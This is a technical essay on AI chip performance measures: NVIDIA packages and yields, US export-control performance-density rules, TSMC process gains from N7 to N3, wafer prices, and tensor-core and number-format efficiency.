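The same effect appears in NVIDIA's overall sales. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and, two quarters later, 329,000 of them and 521,000 B200s. (These figures exclude the H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market.) The number of packages rose by only 7%, but their total computing power rose 2.1-fold, so the average package became 1.9 times as powerful in six months. The total silicon area rose by 73%, so throughput per square millimetre rose by only 20%.

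The 20% may itself be too high, because Epoch AI counts every B200 as 2.53 H100s, which is the ratio for the faster version. If all of these B200s had been the ordinary version, the gain per square millimetre would have been under 10%.

### Why NVIDIA put two dies in a package

NVIDIA moved to two dies because the reticle limit left almost no room on one. The reticle is the patterned plate through which the printing machine shines its light, and on current machines it limits a die to 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². The H100's die fills 95% of that area. A designer who wants many more transistors must therefore wait for a denser process or add another die.

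Two dies are as useful as one large die only if data can move between them quickly. When two dies share a matrix multiplication, each often needs numbers that the other has produced or holds in its memory, and its tensor cores sit idle until those numbers arrive. NVIDIA sold multi-die products before Blackwell, such as the K80. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the K80's dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the circuit board, whereas Blackwell's use a purpose-built link called the NVIDIA High-Bandwidth Interface. Peak throughput doesn't capture this improvement, since two dies have the same combined peak however fast the link is. The link also slightly lowers throughput per square millimetre, because it takes up some area that does no arithmetic.

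Splitting a processor into several dies also wastes less silicon. Tiny defects are scattered over every wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If the defects fall at random, then

share of dies without a defect = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Yield is the share of dies that work. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 814 mm² die (8.14 cm²) has a yield of e^(−0.814), or 44%. A single 1,628 mm² die, if a machine could print one, would have a yield of 20%. With two separate dies, NVIDIA can discard the bad ones and join the good ones, so 44% of the silicon ends up in working packages. The same wafers therefore supply 2.3 times as many packages as they would with the single large die.

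That advantage depends entirely on testing the dies before joining them. If NVIDIA paired dies at random, both would be free of defects in 44% × 44% of cases, or about 20%, the same as for the giant die.

Actual yields are higher than this formula predicts, because NVIDIA can sell an H100 with up to 12 of its 144 streaming multiprocessors switched off. Suppose the multiprocessors cover half the die and each defect there disables one of them. Almost no die would have more than 12 such defects, so in practice only defects in the other half would make a die unusable, and the yield would rise from 44% to 67%.

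Dean's estimate of TSMC's capacity seems to leave out this kind of rescue. It assumed that 2.5 million wafers could supply 70 million working H100-sized dies, or 28 per wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 63 whole dies of that size, so 28 working dies implies a yield of 44%. At a 67% yield, the same wafers would supply about 105 million working dies, which would strengthen Dean's conclusion that wafers were not the bottleneck.

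### Which silicon to count

The H100 is simple to measure because all its processor circuits are on one die. Other designers split a processor into smaller dies called chiplets. They can then make the arithmetic circuits on the newest process and the input/output circuits, which communicate with memory and other chips, on an older, cheaper one. AMD builds its MI300 series this way.

Whether a chip beats the H100 on throughput per square millimetre can depend on which dies a forecaster counts. Suppose a chip has the H100's throughput, 600 mm² of compute dies and 600 mm² of input/output dies. It has 1.36 times the H100's throughput per square millimetre if the forecaster counts only the compute dies, and 0.68 times if the forecaster counts both kinds.

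Counting both kinds of die is fairer in a comparison with the H100, whose 814 mm² includes its input/output circuits. But someone estimating how many such chips TSMC could make on its newest process should count only the compute dies, because the others come from a different production line.

An AI chip's memory uses more silicon than its processor. An H100 has five stacks of eight memory dies, and at roughly 100 mm² each they total 4,000 mm², about five times the processor's area. Forecasters normally exclude this area, which is sensible because memory companies make the dies in their own factories and the dies do no arithmetic. It is less clear whether to exclude the base die at the bottom of each stack. It holds control circuits instead of stored data, and if a memory company orders its base dies from TSMC, they compete with processors for the same kind of production capacity.

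A forecaster could also divide throughput by the area of the whole wafer, including the edges and discarded dies. The wafer measures about 70,700 mm², and its 28 working H100 dies cover 22,800 mm² of that, or 32%. Throughput per square millimetre of wafer is therefore about a third of throughput per square millimetre of die.

This constant loss cancels out when we compare two chips with similar dies and yields, but not when die size changes. At the same defect density, and still without spares, a wafer of dies half the H100's size would supply about 94 good ones, covering 54% of the wafer. If a package with two of these smaller dies matched the H100's throughput per square millimetre of die, each wafer would still provide 1.7 times as much computing power. Defect density can also change. A new process usually has more defects in its first years, so its first chips improve less per wafer than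 per square millimetre of working die.

### Performance density in US export rules

US export law uses a version of this measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a limit on "performance density" to the existing limits on AI chips. The bureau, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep China from obtaining the chips used to train advanced AI models. It said that without the new limit, a buyer could get around a limit on each chip by buying enough smaller data-centre chips to match the restricted ones.

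The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, defines it in terms of Total Processing Performance (TPP), the product of operations per second and bit length that Dean's model also uses:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in mm²

TPP is a chip's theoretical peak performance in dense arithmetic, summed over all its processing units. For the H100 it is about 15,830, and dividing that by the die area gives a performance density of 19.4.

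A data-centre chip falls under the controls if it meets any of four conditions:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The bureau set these thresholds in 2023, and the January 2025 text repeats them. The bureau revised its chip rules again in November 2026, but a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800, so most of the density conditions don't affect gaming hardware.

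The A100 is just above both upper-tier limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of 6.04. The density limit can also cover smaller chips that fall below the TPP limit. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800. With a per-chip TPP limit alone, a buyer could import all four and reassemble most of an H100's capability. But each quarter would have the same performance density as the whole chip, 19.4, and so would stay in the upper tier.

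Dividing a chip into very small pieces does avoid the density conditions, which begin at a TPP of 1,600. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583. But a buyer would then need ten times as many chips and the links to connect them, and would lose some performance to communication.

NVIDIA's H20 shows how a chip can fit under these limits. Epoch AI counts it as about 0.15 H100s, which implies a TPP of 2,368, just under the third condition's threshold of 2,400. If its die is the size of the H100's, its performance density is 2.9, just under the fourth condition's threshold of 3.2. A chip with the same throughput on a die smaller than 740 mm² would have been controlled, so the density limit favours a seller who uses a large die inefficiently. This partly serves the bureau's purpose, because each unit of computing power the buyer gets then takes far more silicon to make.

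The "applicable" die area is the area of all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the part that carries current stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. They are the usual design from about the 16-nanometre generation onward. Older dies with flat transistors don't count. If they did, a seller could lower a chip's score by adding cheap, idle silicon to the package. The quarter-H100, for example, has an area of about 204 mm², and adding 465 mm² would take it out of the upper tier.

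For a chip made of chiplets, this official area includes input/output dies if they have non-planar transistors, even when TSMC makes them on an older process than the compute dies. It excludes ordinary memory dies, though it might include a base die made on a modern logic process. For separate memory products, the rules instead divide bandwidth by the area of the stack or package, with a limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This area is the footprint, so adding layers to a stack doesn't increase it.

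Some of the newer rules do not use die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies. The B200 does not, because its 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic gives it a TPP of 40,000. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that policy changes of this kind could shrink the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

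The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 300 of the faster B200s. Because the threshold applies to the chips' combined performance, it covers large numbers of small chips without a density limit. But a regulator has to find out which chips a data centre contains to apply it, whereas it can check performance density from a single chip's specifications.

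### Dollars, watts and memory

Die area is a poor denominator for chip buyers, because they pay for hardware and electricity. Epoch AI lists the A100 at $12,000 and 400 watts, the H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts, and the faster version of the B200 at $37,000 and 1,200 watts. Progress looks very different depending on whether the same throughput gains are divided by area, price or power.

| Denominator | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | How much computing power will we get from ... |
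|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 3.2 | 2.5 | a given number of chips? |
| mm² of processor die | 3.2 | 1.3 | a given amount of silicon? |
| Dollar of chip price | 1.5 | 1.7 | a given hardware budget? |
| Watt of rated power | 1.8 | 1.5 | a given supply of electricity? |

With the B200, progress slowed sharply per square millimetre but sped up a little per dollar. Over both steps, throughput rose 4.1-fold per square millimetre but only about 2.6-fold per dollar and 2.7-fold per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the mid-2000s improved faster per watt than per dollar. A forecast of AI training costs based on the gain in silicon efficiency would have been much too optimistic about the H100 and too pessimistic about the B200.

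The price of a chip has little to do with how much silicon is in it. NVIDIA charged about twice as much for the H100 as for the A100, though the dies are nearly the same size. Even if a wafer cost $20,000 and supplied only 28 working dies, each die would cost about $700, or 3% of the H100's price. The rest pays for memory, packaging, development and a large profit. So performance per dollar depends heavily on what NVIDIA can charge, and a fall in its profit margin would look like technical progress. The difference doesn't matter to a company with a fixed budget, since it can buy more chips when the price falls for either reason.

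Rising wafer prices matter more to the companies that order chips from TSMC. If a wafer on the new process cost 25% more than one on the old, Dean's 1.7-fold gain from the move to N3 would be only 1.36-fold per dollar spent on wafers. A forecaster who measures performance per square millimetre treats old and new silicon as equally easy to obtain. This is reasonable when factories have spare capacity, but it ignores the higher price of new silicon.

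Electricity can limit the supply of usable computing power regardless of how many chips factories make. Dean expected AI data centres to need 62 gigawatts in 2027, at 550 watts for each H100-equivalent. If power companies could connect only 40 gigawatts, about 73 million H100-equivalents could run at full power, instead of the forecast stock of 100 million. Then a chip that improved per square millimetre but not per watt would not increase the total computing power that could run.

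Dividing by any of these denominators can still mislead if the numerator is a poor measure of performance. NVIDIA's B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory, has the same 8-bit throughput as the B200 in Epoch AI's data but costs $43,000 and draws 1,400 watts, so its throughput per dollar and per watt are both 14% lower. Customers still bought more B300s than B200s in the third quarter of 2025, presumably because they valued features that 8-bit throughput doesn't measure.

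In principle, a forecaster can use any of the four denominators and get the same total, provided the supply estimate is in the same unit. In Dean's figures for 2027, dividing $1 trillion of spending by $15,000 per H100-equivalent gives 67 million H100-equivalents produced, compared with 60 million from silicon area. The closeness of these totals isn't independent support for the forecast, because both come from the same model. In practice, the denominators differ in how easy their supply is to predict and how soon it runs out.

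Dean multiplied by silicon area, but expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production while TSMC had wafers to spare. Area therefore stands in for packaging and memory, which works only if each square millimetre of processor keeps needing the same amount of both. Suppose memory supply grew 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2027, as the forecast implies, but designers put 1.5 times as much memory beside each square millimetre of processor. The silicon they could use would then grow only 3-fold, to 16.5 million H100-sized units instead of 25 million. Production in 2027 would be about 40 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million, even if performance per unit of area improved exactly as Dean expected.

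## How much does a new manufacturing process add?

Dean credited the move from N4 to N3 with a 1.7-fold gain but did not break it down. TSMC publishes enough about its processes for us to check whether that figure is reasonable.

A new process can offer more transistors per square millimetre, faster transistors at the same power, or lower power at the same speed. For N3E, the main version of N3, TSMC advertises about 1.6 times the logic density of N5, about 20% more speed and a power saving of over 30%. (Logic is the circuitry that calculates, rather than storing data or communicating with other chips.) Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025) lists the speed gain as 18% and the power saving as 34%. A chip can't have the full speed gain and the full power saving at the same time.

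### Speed or power

When a circuit switches, it charges or discharges its wires and transistors. The power this takes depends on their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), on the voltage, and on how often they switch:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

A newer process lowers a circuit's capacitance and lets its transistors run as fast as before at a lower voltage, so the circuit uses less power at the same clock speed. A designer can keep that saving or raise the clock speed until the circuit draws as much power as before. But a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the square of voltage, so a 34% power saving allows only an 18% increase in speed.

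These two figures imply that power consumption rises roughly as clock frequency to the power of 2.5, because 1.18^2.5 × 0.66 is almost exactly 1. A designer can also choose a point in between, such as a 10% faster clock with about 16% less power.

Higher density also uses up the power saving. If a designer puts 1.6 times as many transistors on a die of the same size, and each uses 66% of the old power, the die draws 1.06 times as much power as before (1.6 × 0.66), even at the same clock speed.

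For decades this was less of a problem, because power per transistor fell about as fast as transistors shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Sun and colleagues found that power per square millimetre stayed roughly level across most processes, but that 7-nanometre GPUs were above the 98th percentile of the others. They had only eight such GPUs, so the 7-nanometre result is tentative.

Designers also trade density for speed. In these processes, current flows through a transistor along thin vertical fins, and a transistor with more fins switches faster but takes up more room. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculates that N3E's densest building blocks hold 215.6 million transistors per square millimetre and its high-performance ones as few as 124.0 million. That 1.7-fold range within one process is wider than the advertised 1.6-fold gain from N5 to N3E. The advertised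 figure is for the densest layout, so a designer who wants the fastest circuits will get a smaller gain.

### TSMC's figures from N7 to N3

TSMC sells several versions of each process and usually compares a new one with its predecessor, so a forecaster has to chain the comparisons. The figures in the table come from TSMC's own pages, Tom's Hardware, TSMC's introduction of N4P (TSMC, 2021), and *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* (Frumusanu, 2020), which reported the company's original targets for N3.

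| Change of process | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | +15% | −30% | 1.8x for logic |
| N5 to N4P | +11% | −22% | 1.06x |
| N5 to N3 (2020 target) | +10% to 15% | −25% to 30% | 1.7x for logic |
| N5 to N3E | +18% | −34% | 1.6x for logic, 1.3x for a mixed chip |
| N3E to N3P | +5% | −5% to 10% | 1.04x |
| N3P to N3X | +5% | −7% | 1.10x at equal speed |

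N4P is 11% faster than N5 and 6% faster than N4, so N4 is about 5% faster than N5. TSMC's N4X is another 6% faster than N4P. N4X and N3X are both for designers who want speed above all, and their transistors leak more current when switched off. Tom's Hardware reports that leakage power can be up to 250% higher at N3X's maximum of 1.2 volts.

Most of the N3 figures are relative to N5, but NVIDIA already makes its chips on customised N4-class processes, so using those figures directly would credit N3 with gains that NVIDIA's chips already have. N4P is a reasonable stand-in for NVIDIA's processes. With the improvement from N5 to N4P divided out, N3P is about 12% faster than N4P at the same power (1.18 × 1.05 / 1.11), or uses about 22% less power at the same speed. Its logic is 1.57 times as dense (1.6 × 1.04 / 1.06).

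New processes have sometimes increased density by less than advertised. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put N5's true gain in logic density over N7 at about 52%, compared with the advertised 84%. They draw on Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, which points out that early N5 chips never reached the assumed 171 million transistors per square millimetre. One of them averaged 134 million. NVIDIA's chips became 1.50 times as dense from the A100 to the H100, which used the corresponding processes.

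The original N3 also fell short of TSMC's promises. Its on-chip memory was about 1.05 times as dense as N5's, rather than the promised 1.2 times. According to Patel and Ahmad, it missed its goals for speed, power and yield too, so TSMC developed N3E with looser dimensions and fewer difficult manufacturing steps.

### Memory and input/output circuits barely shrink

The fast memory on a processor die is called SRAM, and it usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. These cells have almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that an N3E cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres, exactly as much as an N5 cell. The original N3 got it down to 0.0199. (Memory shrinks again on N2, the generation after N3.)

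Input/output circuits also gain little. They drive signals through the package to memory and other chips, so their transistors and connections must be large enough to carry the current, even as logic shrinks. TSMC's 2020 target for analog circuits, which include much of the input/output, was 1.1 times the density of N5. WikiChip Fuse describes analog density on N3E as essentially unchanged.

The gain for a whole die therefore depends on what is on it. For a die whose old area divides into shares,

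density gain = 1 / (logic share / logic gain + memory share / memory gain + input/output share / input/output gain)

An 800 mm² die on N4P might be 60% logic, 20% memory and 20% input/output, though these shares are illustrative rather than NVIDIA's. On N3P, the 480 mm² of logic shrinks by a factor of 1.57, to 306 mm². The memory and input/output circuits shrink only by the factor of 1.04 that N3P adds through better optics, from 160 to 154 mm² each. The whole design takes about 613 mm², so density rises by a factor of 800 / 613, or 1.30.

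| Logic | Memory | Input/output | Density gain, N4P to N3P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.42 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 1.16 |

The last row uses Frumusanu's rule-of-thumb split for modern chips, though a GPU probably has a smaller share of memory. Vladimir's estimate of a 1.4-fold density gain from Blackwell to Rubin would require a die that is about 76% logic.

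TSMC's mixed figure of 1.3 for N3E is based on a chip that is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog. With those shares, the formula gives only 1.23 if nothing but the logic shrinks. The result is exactly 1.3 if the shares describe the new chip instead of the old one, because the old area is then 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 times the new. The shares change as a chip shrinks, so a forecaster has to know which chip the shares describe.

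In WikiChip Fuse's example, memory takes up 17.6% of the area of a 10-billion-transistor chip on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3. The design gains less from each new process because memory, which has stopped shrinking, fills a larger share of the chip.

### What would a 1.7-fold gain require?

On the illustrative die, higher density accounts for a factor of 1.30 in Dean's 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.31 must come from elsewhere, and TSMC offers only 12% more speed at equal power. Adding that speed would also increase the die's power use, and even without it, a die with 1.30 times as many transistors, each using 78% of the old power, draws 1.02 times as much power as before.

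A designer could also change what is on the die. Peak throughput measures only arithmetic, so NVIDIA could keep the same amount of memory and input/output and give all the freed area to logic. Logic would then fill 492 mm² at 1.57 times the density, giving 1.61 times as much logic circuitry as before. The table assumes that throughput grows with logic and that nearly all the power goes into logic, and it uses the exponent of 2.5 from above for changes in clock speed.

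| Use of the new process on 800 mm² | Clock | Throughput | Power per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of everything in the old proportions | same | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| All freed area to logic | −9% | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| All freed area to logic | same | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| All freed area to logic | +6% | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| More of everything in the old proportions | +31% | 1.70 | 2.0 |

So without extra power, the process supports a gain of about 1.3 to 1.5, and the upper end requires a chip with relatively less memory and input/output for each multiplier. NVIDIA can reach 1.7 only by using 1.4 to 2 times as much power per square millimetre. That may be possible, since by Dean's figures Rubin uses about 1.4 times as much power per unit of silicon as the H100.

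The figure of 1.7 is therefore a defensible forecast of what a chip on N3 would achieve, but it overstates the contribution of the process, because part of the gain comes from heavier power supplies and better cooling. A company that has already raised the power can't count on the same increase again, so 1.7 may be too high for the generation after N3.

The 1.7 may come from TSMC's 2020 target for N3, which was a 1.7x gain in logic density, but Dean didn't name a source and the match may be a coincidence. If Dean used that target, the figure has three problems: it is relative to N5 rather than N4, it describes a version of N3 that TSMC largely replaced, and it covers only the part of the die that shrinks well.

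### *Defying Moore*: from peak speed to running programs

Peak throughput is the most favourable measure of a new process. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, estimates how much faster AI programs actually run. It asks whether a chip made on an old 12-nanometre process could match NVIDIA's chips on 7 and 5 nanometres, a practical question for China, which US export controls cut off from the newer processes. It starts from these estimates of how the processes differ:

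| Relative to 12 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Delay is the time a circuit takes to switch, so a delay of 0.45 means that it could run about 2.2 times as fast.

The article then sorts the operations in an AI program by what limits them. Compute-bound operations, such as large matrix multiplications, keep the arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth-bound operations wait for data to stream in from memory. Latency-bound operations do neither: they are small or irregular, and lose their time to delays between steps. If r is the share of running time that each type takes on the old chip, and s is how much faster it runs on the new one, then

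speedup = 1 / (r_bandwidth / s_bandwidth + r_compute / s_compute + r_latency / s_latency)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. The parts that don't get faster take up a growing share of the time and limit the overall speedup.

From 12 to 3 nanometres, on a die of about 800 mm² in both cases, the article has compute-bound work running 14.5 times as fast, from 6.7 times the density and 2.165 times the speed. Latency-bound work gains a power of the density, for example its square root, which is 2.6. Bandwidth-bound work gains nothing, because the article assumes that the memory stays the same. For large language models it uses 64% compute-bound, 26% bandwidth-bound and 10% latency-bound work:

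speedup = 1 / (0.26 / 1 + 0.64 / 14.5 + 0.10 / 2.6) = 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039) = 2.9

Memory now accounts for nearly all of the remaining running time, taking 0.26 of the original total. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no latency, the speedup would rise only to 3.8.

The same calculation gives a 2.0-fold gain from 12 to 7 nanometres and a 2.6-fold gain from 12 to 5. Dividing the 2.9-fold gain from 12 to 3 nanometres by 2.0 gives a 1.45-fold gain from 7 to 3. For a wider set of AI programs, the article reports a 2.1-fold gain from 12 to 3 nanometres and a 1.3-fold gain from 7 to 3. The article contrasts the 2.9-fold gain with the eightfold gain that people traditionally expected from three generations.

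The step from 5 to 3 nanometres is the closest match to NVIDIA's move from N4 to N3, and its speedup is only 1.12 (2.9 / 2.6). But the article's table implies a 1.78-fold gain in peak arithmetic for the same step, if the gains in density (1.57 times) and speed (1.13 times) both count in full. That is close to Dean's 1.7. Dean was forecasting peak throughput, so the 1.12 speedup doesn't contradict that forecast.

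From NVIDIA's 12-nanometre V100 to its H100, the table implies 4.5 times the density and 2.0 times the clock, or an 8.9-fold gain in peak arithmetic. The actual gain was close to this, at 7.9-fold, because a 1.7-fold increase in operations per transistor made up most of the shortfall in density and clock. Density rose 3.8-fold and the clock only 1.2-fold, so the table greatly overestimates how much of the available speed NVIDIA would use.

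### Does the model match the measurements?

The article tests its formula on the step from the V100 to the A100. For each program, it predicts the speedup from the two chips' specifications and the measured share of V100 running time spent on each type of operation. It then compares the prediction with the speedup measured by running the program on both chips.

| Program | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
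| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| SSD-ResNet-34 (object detection) | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| BERT (language) | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| DLRM (recommendation) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| RNN-T (speech recognition) | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| UNET (medical images) | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Five of the six predictions are too high, mostly by 10% to 20%. The largest error is for DLRM, which spends 65% of its time on latency-bound work. Tests on single operations point to the same weakness. The model was nearly exact for bandwidth-bound operations and up to 18% too high for compute-bound ones, but it predicted a 1.6x gain for latency-bound operations that gained only 1.2x to 1.4x.

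These results support the formula, but they don't test the assumption behind the 2.9, which is that memory speed stays constant. The article's check used the A100's real memory speed, and bandwidth-bound operations ran 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast on that chip. With memory speed held constant, the predicted gain for BERT falls from 2.3 to about 1.8, below the measured 2.1, and the predicted gain for ResNet-50 falls from 2.0 to about 1.4, below the measured 1.7.

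The article holds memory constant because a designer can connect fast memory to a chip made on an old process. Interfaces for HBM2, the memory in the V100 and A100, exist even at 16 nanometres. This is a fair way to isolate the process, but it is becoming harder to separate the two because better memory will depend partly on logic manufacturing. The memory maker SK Hynix plans to use a TSMC logic process for the bottom die of its HBM4 stacks, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*.

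Constant memory speed is the wrong assumption for forecasting whole chips. Memory speed rose about 1.7-fold from the V100 to the A100 and 2.2-fold from the A100 to the H100, or 3.7-fold in total. If it rises by that much between the 12-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips, the speedup is 6.5-fold instead of 2.9-fold. The gain from 7 to 3 nanometres becomes about 2.6-fold instead of 1.45-fold. So most of the gap between the article's result and the traditional eightfold expectation comes from holding memory speed constant.

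The formula also requires the shares of running time on the old chip, but the article's 64% is for a hypothetical 3-nanometre successor to the H100. The article's measurements on the V100, a 12-nanometre chip, are a better starting point. With them, the formula gives speedups from 12 to 3 nanometres of 3.2 for BERT, 1.7 for ResNet-50 and 4.5 for RNN-T, so 2.9 is not the upper limit, contrary to the article.

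The second half of *Defying Moore* keeps the process at 12 nanometres and changes the design. It describes a chip, Galileo, that drops much of a GPU's general-purpose machinery and moves data between its cores more efficiently. One version, with a 498 mm² die and about the same peak throughput as the A100, is 2.2 times as fast as the A100 in AI training and 2.5 times as fast in inference. A larger version, at 830 mm², is 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast in inference, although it is slower at training BERT.

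Galileo exists only as a simulation, but the article compares it with the measured performance of real products. The article also assumes a clock of 2.4 GHz at 12 nanometres, where the V100 reached 1.53 GHz. The result is weak evidence that such a chip would beat an H100. It is better evidence that two chips with equal peak throughput can differ about twofold in useful speed, a difference that a forecast based on peak figures would miss.

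### Do wafer prices cancel the gain?

Denser transistors are cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises by less than the density:

change in cost per transistor = wafer price ratio / density ratio

In 2022, Patel and Ahmad estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. Assuming equal yields, a transistor would be about 13% cheaper with the densest layout, which increases transistor density by 56%. They called this the weakest improvement from any major process in more than 50 years. With a typical chip's 30% density increase, and the same assumption about yields, a transistor would be 4% more expensive.

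*Defying Moore* is slightly more optimistic, with a 4% fall in cost per transistor from 5 to 3 nanometres. But its figures also show a 3-nanometre wafer costing 24% more, with 1.57 times the density, which should make each transistor 21% cheaper. The 4% figure makes sense if the cost estimate allows for parts of the chip that don't shrink.

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and reports of them conflict. TechPowerUp reported that wafers on 4-nanometre-class processes would rise from $18,000 to about $20,000, and that 3-nanometre wafers cost $20,000 or more. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one source that puts 3-nanometre wafers at around $20,000 and another that puts them at $25,000 to $27,000. Whether the 3-nanometre process makes transistors cheaper depends on which price is right.

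| N4 wafer | N3 wafer | Price ratio | Cost per transistor at 1.30 times the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 1.00 | −23% |
| $20,000 | $26,000 | 1.30 | 0% |
| $22,000 | $29,900 | 1.36 | +5% |
| $20,000 | $29,900 | 1.50 | +15% |

The last two rows raise the higher N3 estimate by 15%, with and without a 10% increase for N4. Prices have been rising. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cited a report of increases of up to 15% for 3-nanometre wafers in the second half of 2026, with another 5% to 10% possible in 2027. Culpium found that TSMC was raising prices on every process from 7 nanometres onward, apparently by 5% to 10%. By November, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), chip designers were hearing that wafers from TSMC and its competitors would cost 10% to over 20% more in 2027. Equal increases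 for N3 and N4 make all chips more expensive but don't change which process is the better value.

NVIDIA has less reason to worry about this than a maker of cheap chips, because silicon is a small part of the price of NVIDIA's products. It would also pay more per transistor for a faster chip, because a faster chip brings in more revenue from the same memory, packaging and data centre space.

High prices also suggest scarcity. TrendForce reports that monthly 3-nanometre capacity grew from around 130,000 wafers in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, and that demand for AI chips still far exceeded expectations. Dean had expected wafers to run short only after 2027. If 3-nanometre wafers limit production sooner, a designer can't make up for a small gain per square millimetre by ordering more silicon.

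## How much comes from chip design and smaller number formats?

If a new process supports only a 1.3- to 1.5-fold gain and wafers are scarce, a designer has to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. NVIDIA has done this mainly by building circuits that multiply whole matrices and by storing numbers in fewer bits.

### What a tensor core saves

To do one multiply-add, an ordinary GPU core has to issue an instruction, read its inputs from small stores called registers, do the arithmetic and write the result back. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, put the energy for issuing an instruction at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the energy for a 16-bit multiply-add at 1.5, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

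A tensor core spreads that overhead over many multiply-adds. If one instruction still uses 30 picojoules of overhead but triggers the 64 multiply-adds needed to multiply two four-by-four matrices, the total is 30 + 64 × 1.5 = 126 picojoules, or about 2 per multiply-add instead of 31.5. The 64 multipliers also share one set of control circuits, which leaves more of the die for multipliers.

Tensor cores also reduce data movement. Done separately, 64 multiply-adds need 128 input numbers. A tensor core multiplying two four-by-four matrices does the same 64 with only 32 input numbers, because it uses each one four times. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 4,096 multiply-adds on 512 input numbers, so each number is used 16 times. Patel and Chen say this is why NVIDIA made its tensor cores larger instead of adding more of them. The V100 has eight per streaming multiprocessor, each doing 128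 operations per cycle, while the H100 has four, each doing 1,024.

Larger cores waste more capacity on matrices that don't fit them. If a core handles 64 rows at a time, a matrix with 65 rows needs two passes, and the second uses only one of the 64 rows. Peak throughput figures don't reflect this loss.

Most of the energy saving can happen only once. In the example, cutting overhead from 95% of the energy to 24% improved efficiency by a factor of 16, but removing the rest would improve it by a factor of only 1.3.

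### Why shorter numbers need less silicon

In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers need n² small products. The same is true in binary circuits, so halving the number of digits cuts the core of a multiplier to about a quarter of its size.

The AI formats are floating-point, so each number has a sign, an exponent (the scale) and a fraction (the digits). To multiply two numbers, the circuit multiplies only their fractions and adds their exponents. BF16 has 8 fraction bits, the more precise kind of FP8 has 4, and a 4-bit number has 2, counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. Multiplying two fractions therefore takes 64, 16 and 4 one-bit products, respectively.

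The surrounding circuits shrink less. Wires and registers need half the space for a number half as long, and the adder that keeps the running total hardly shrinks, because the total needs many bits however short the inputs are. Halving the number length therefore usually doubles throughput, since a path that carried one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit ones. The adder is large enough that NVIDIA reduced its precision in the H100. Patel and Chen report that the chip's 8-bit mode keeps totals in a 22-bit format instead of a 32-bit one. To protect training accuracy, they report, developers have to move partial totals to the ordinary cores at intervals, which adds work that the specification sheet doesn't show.

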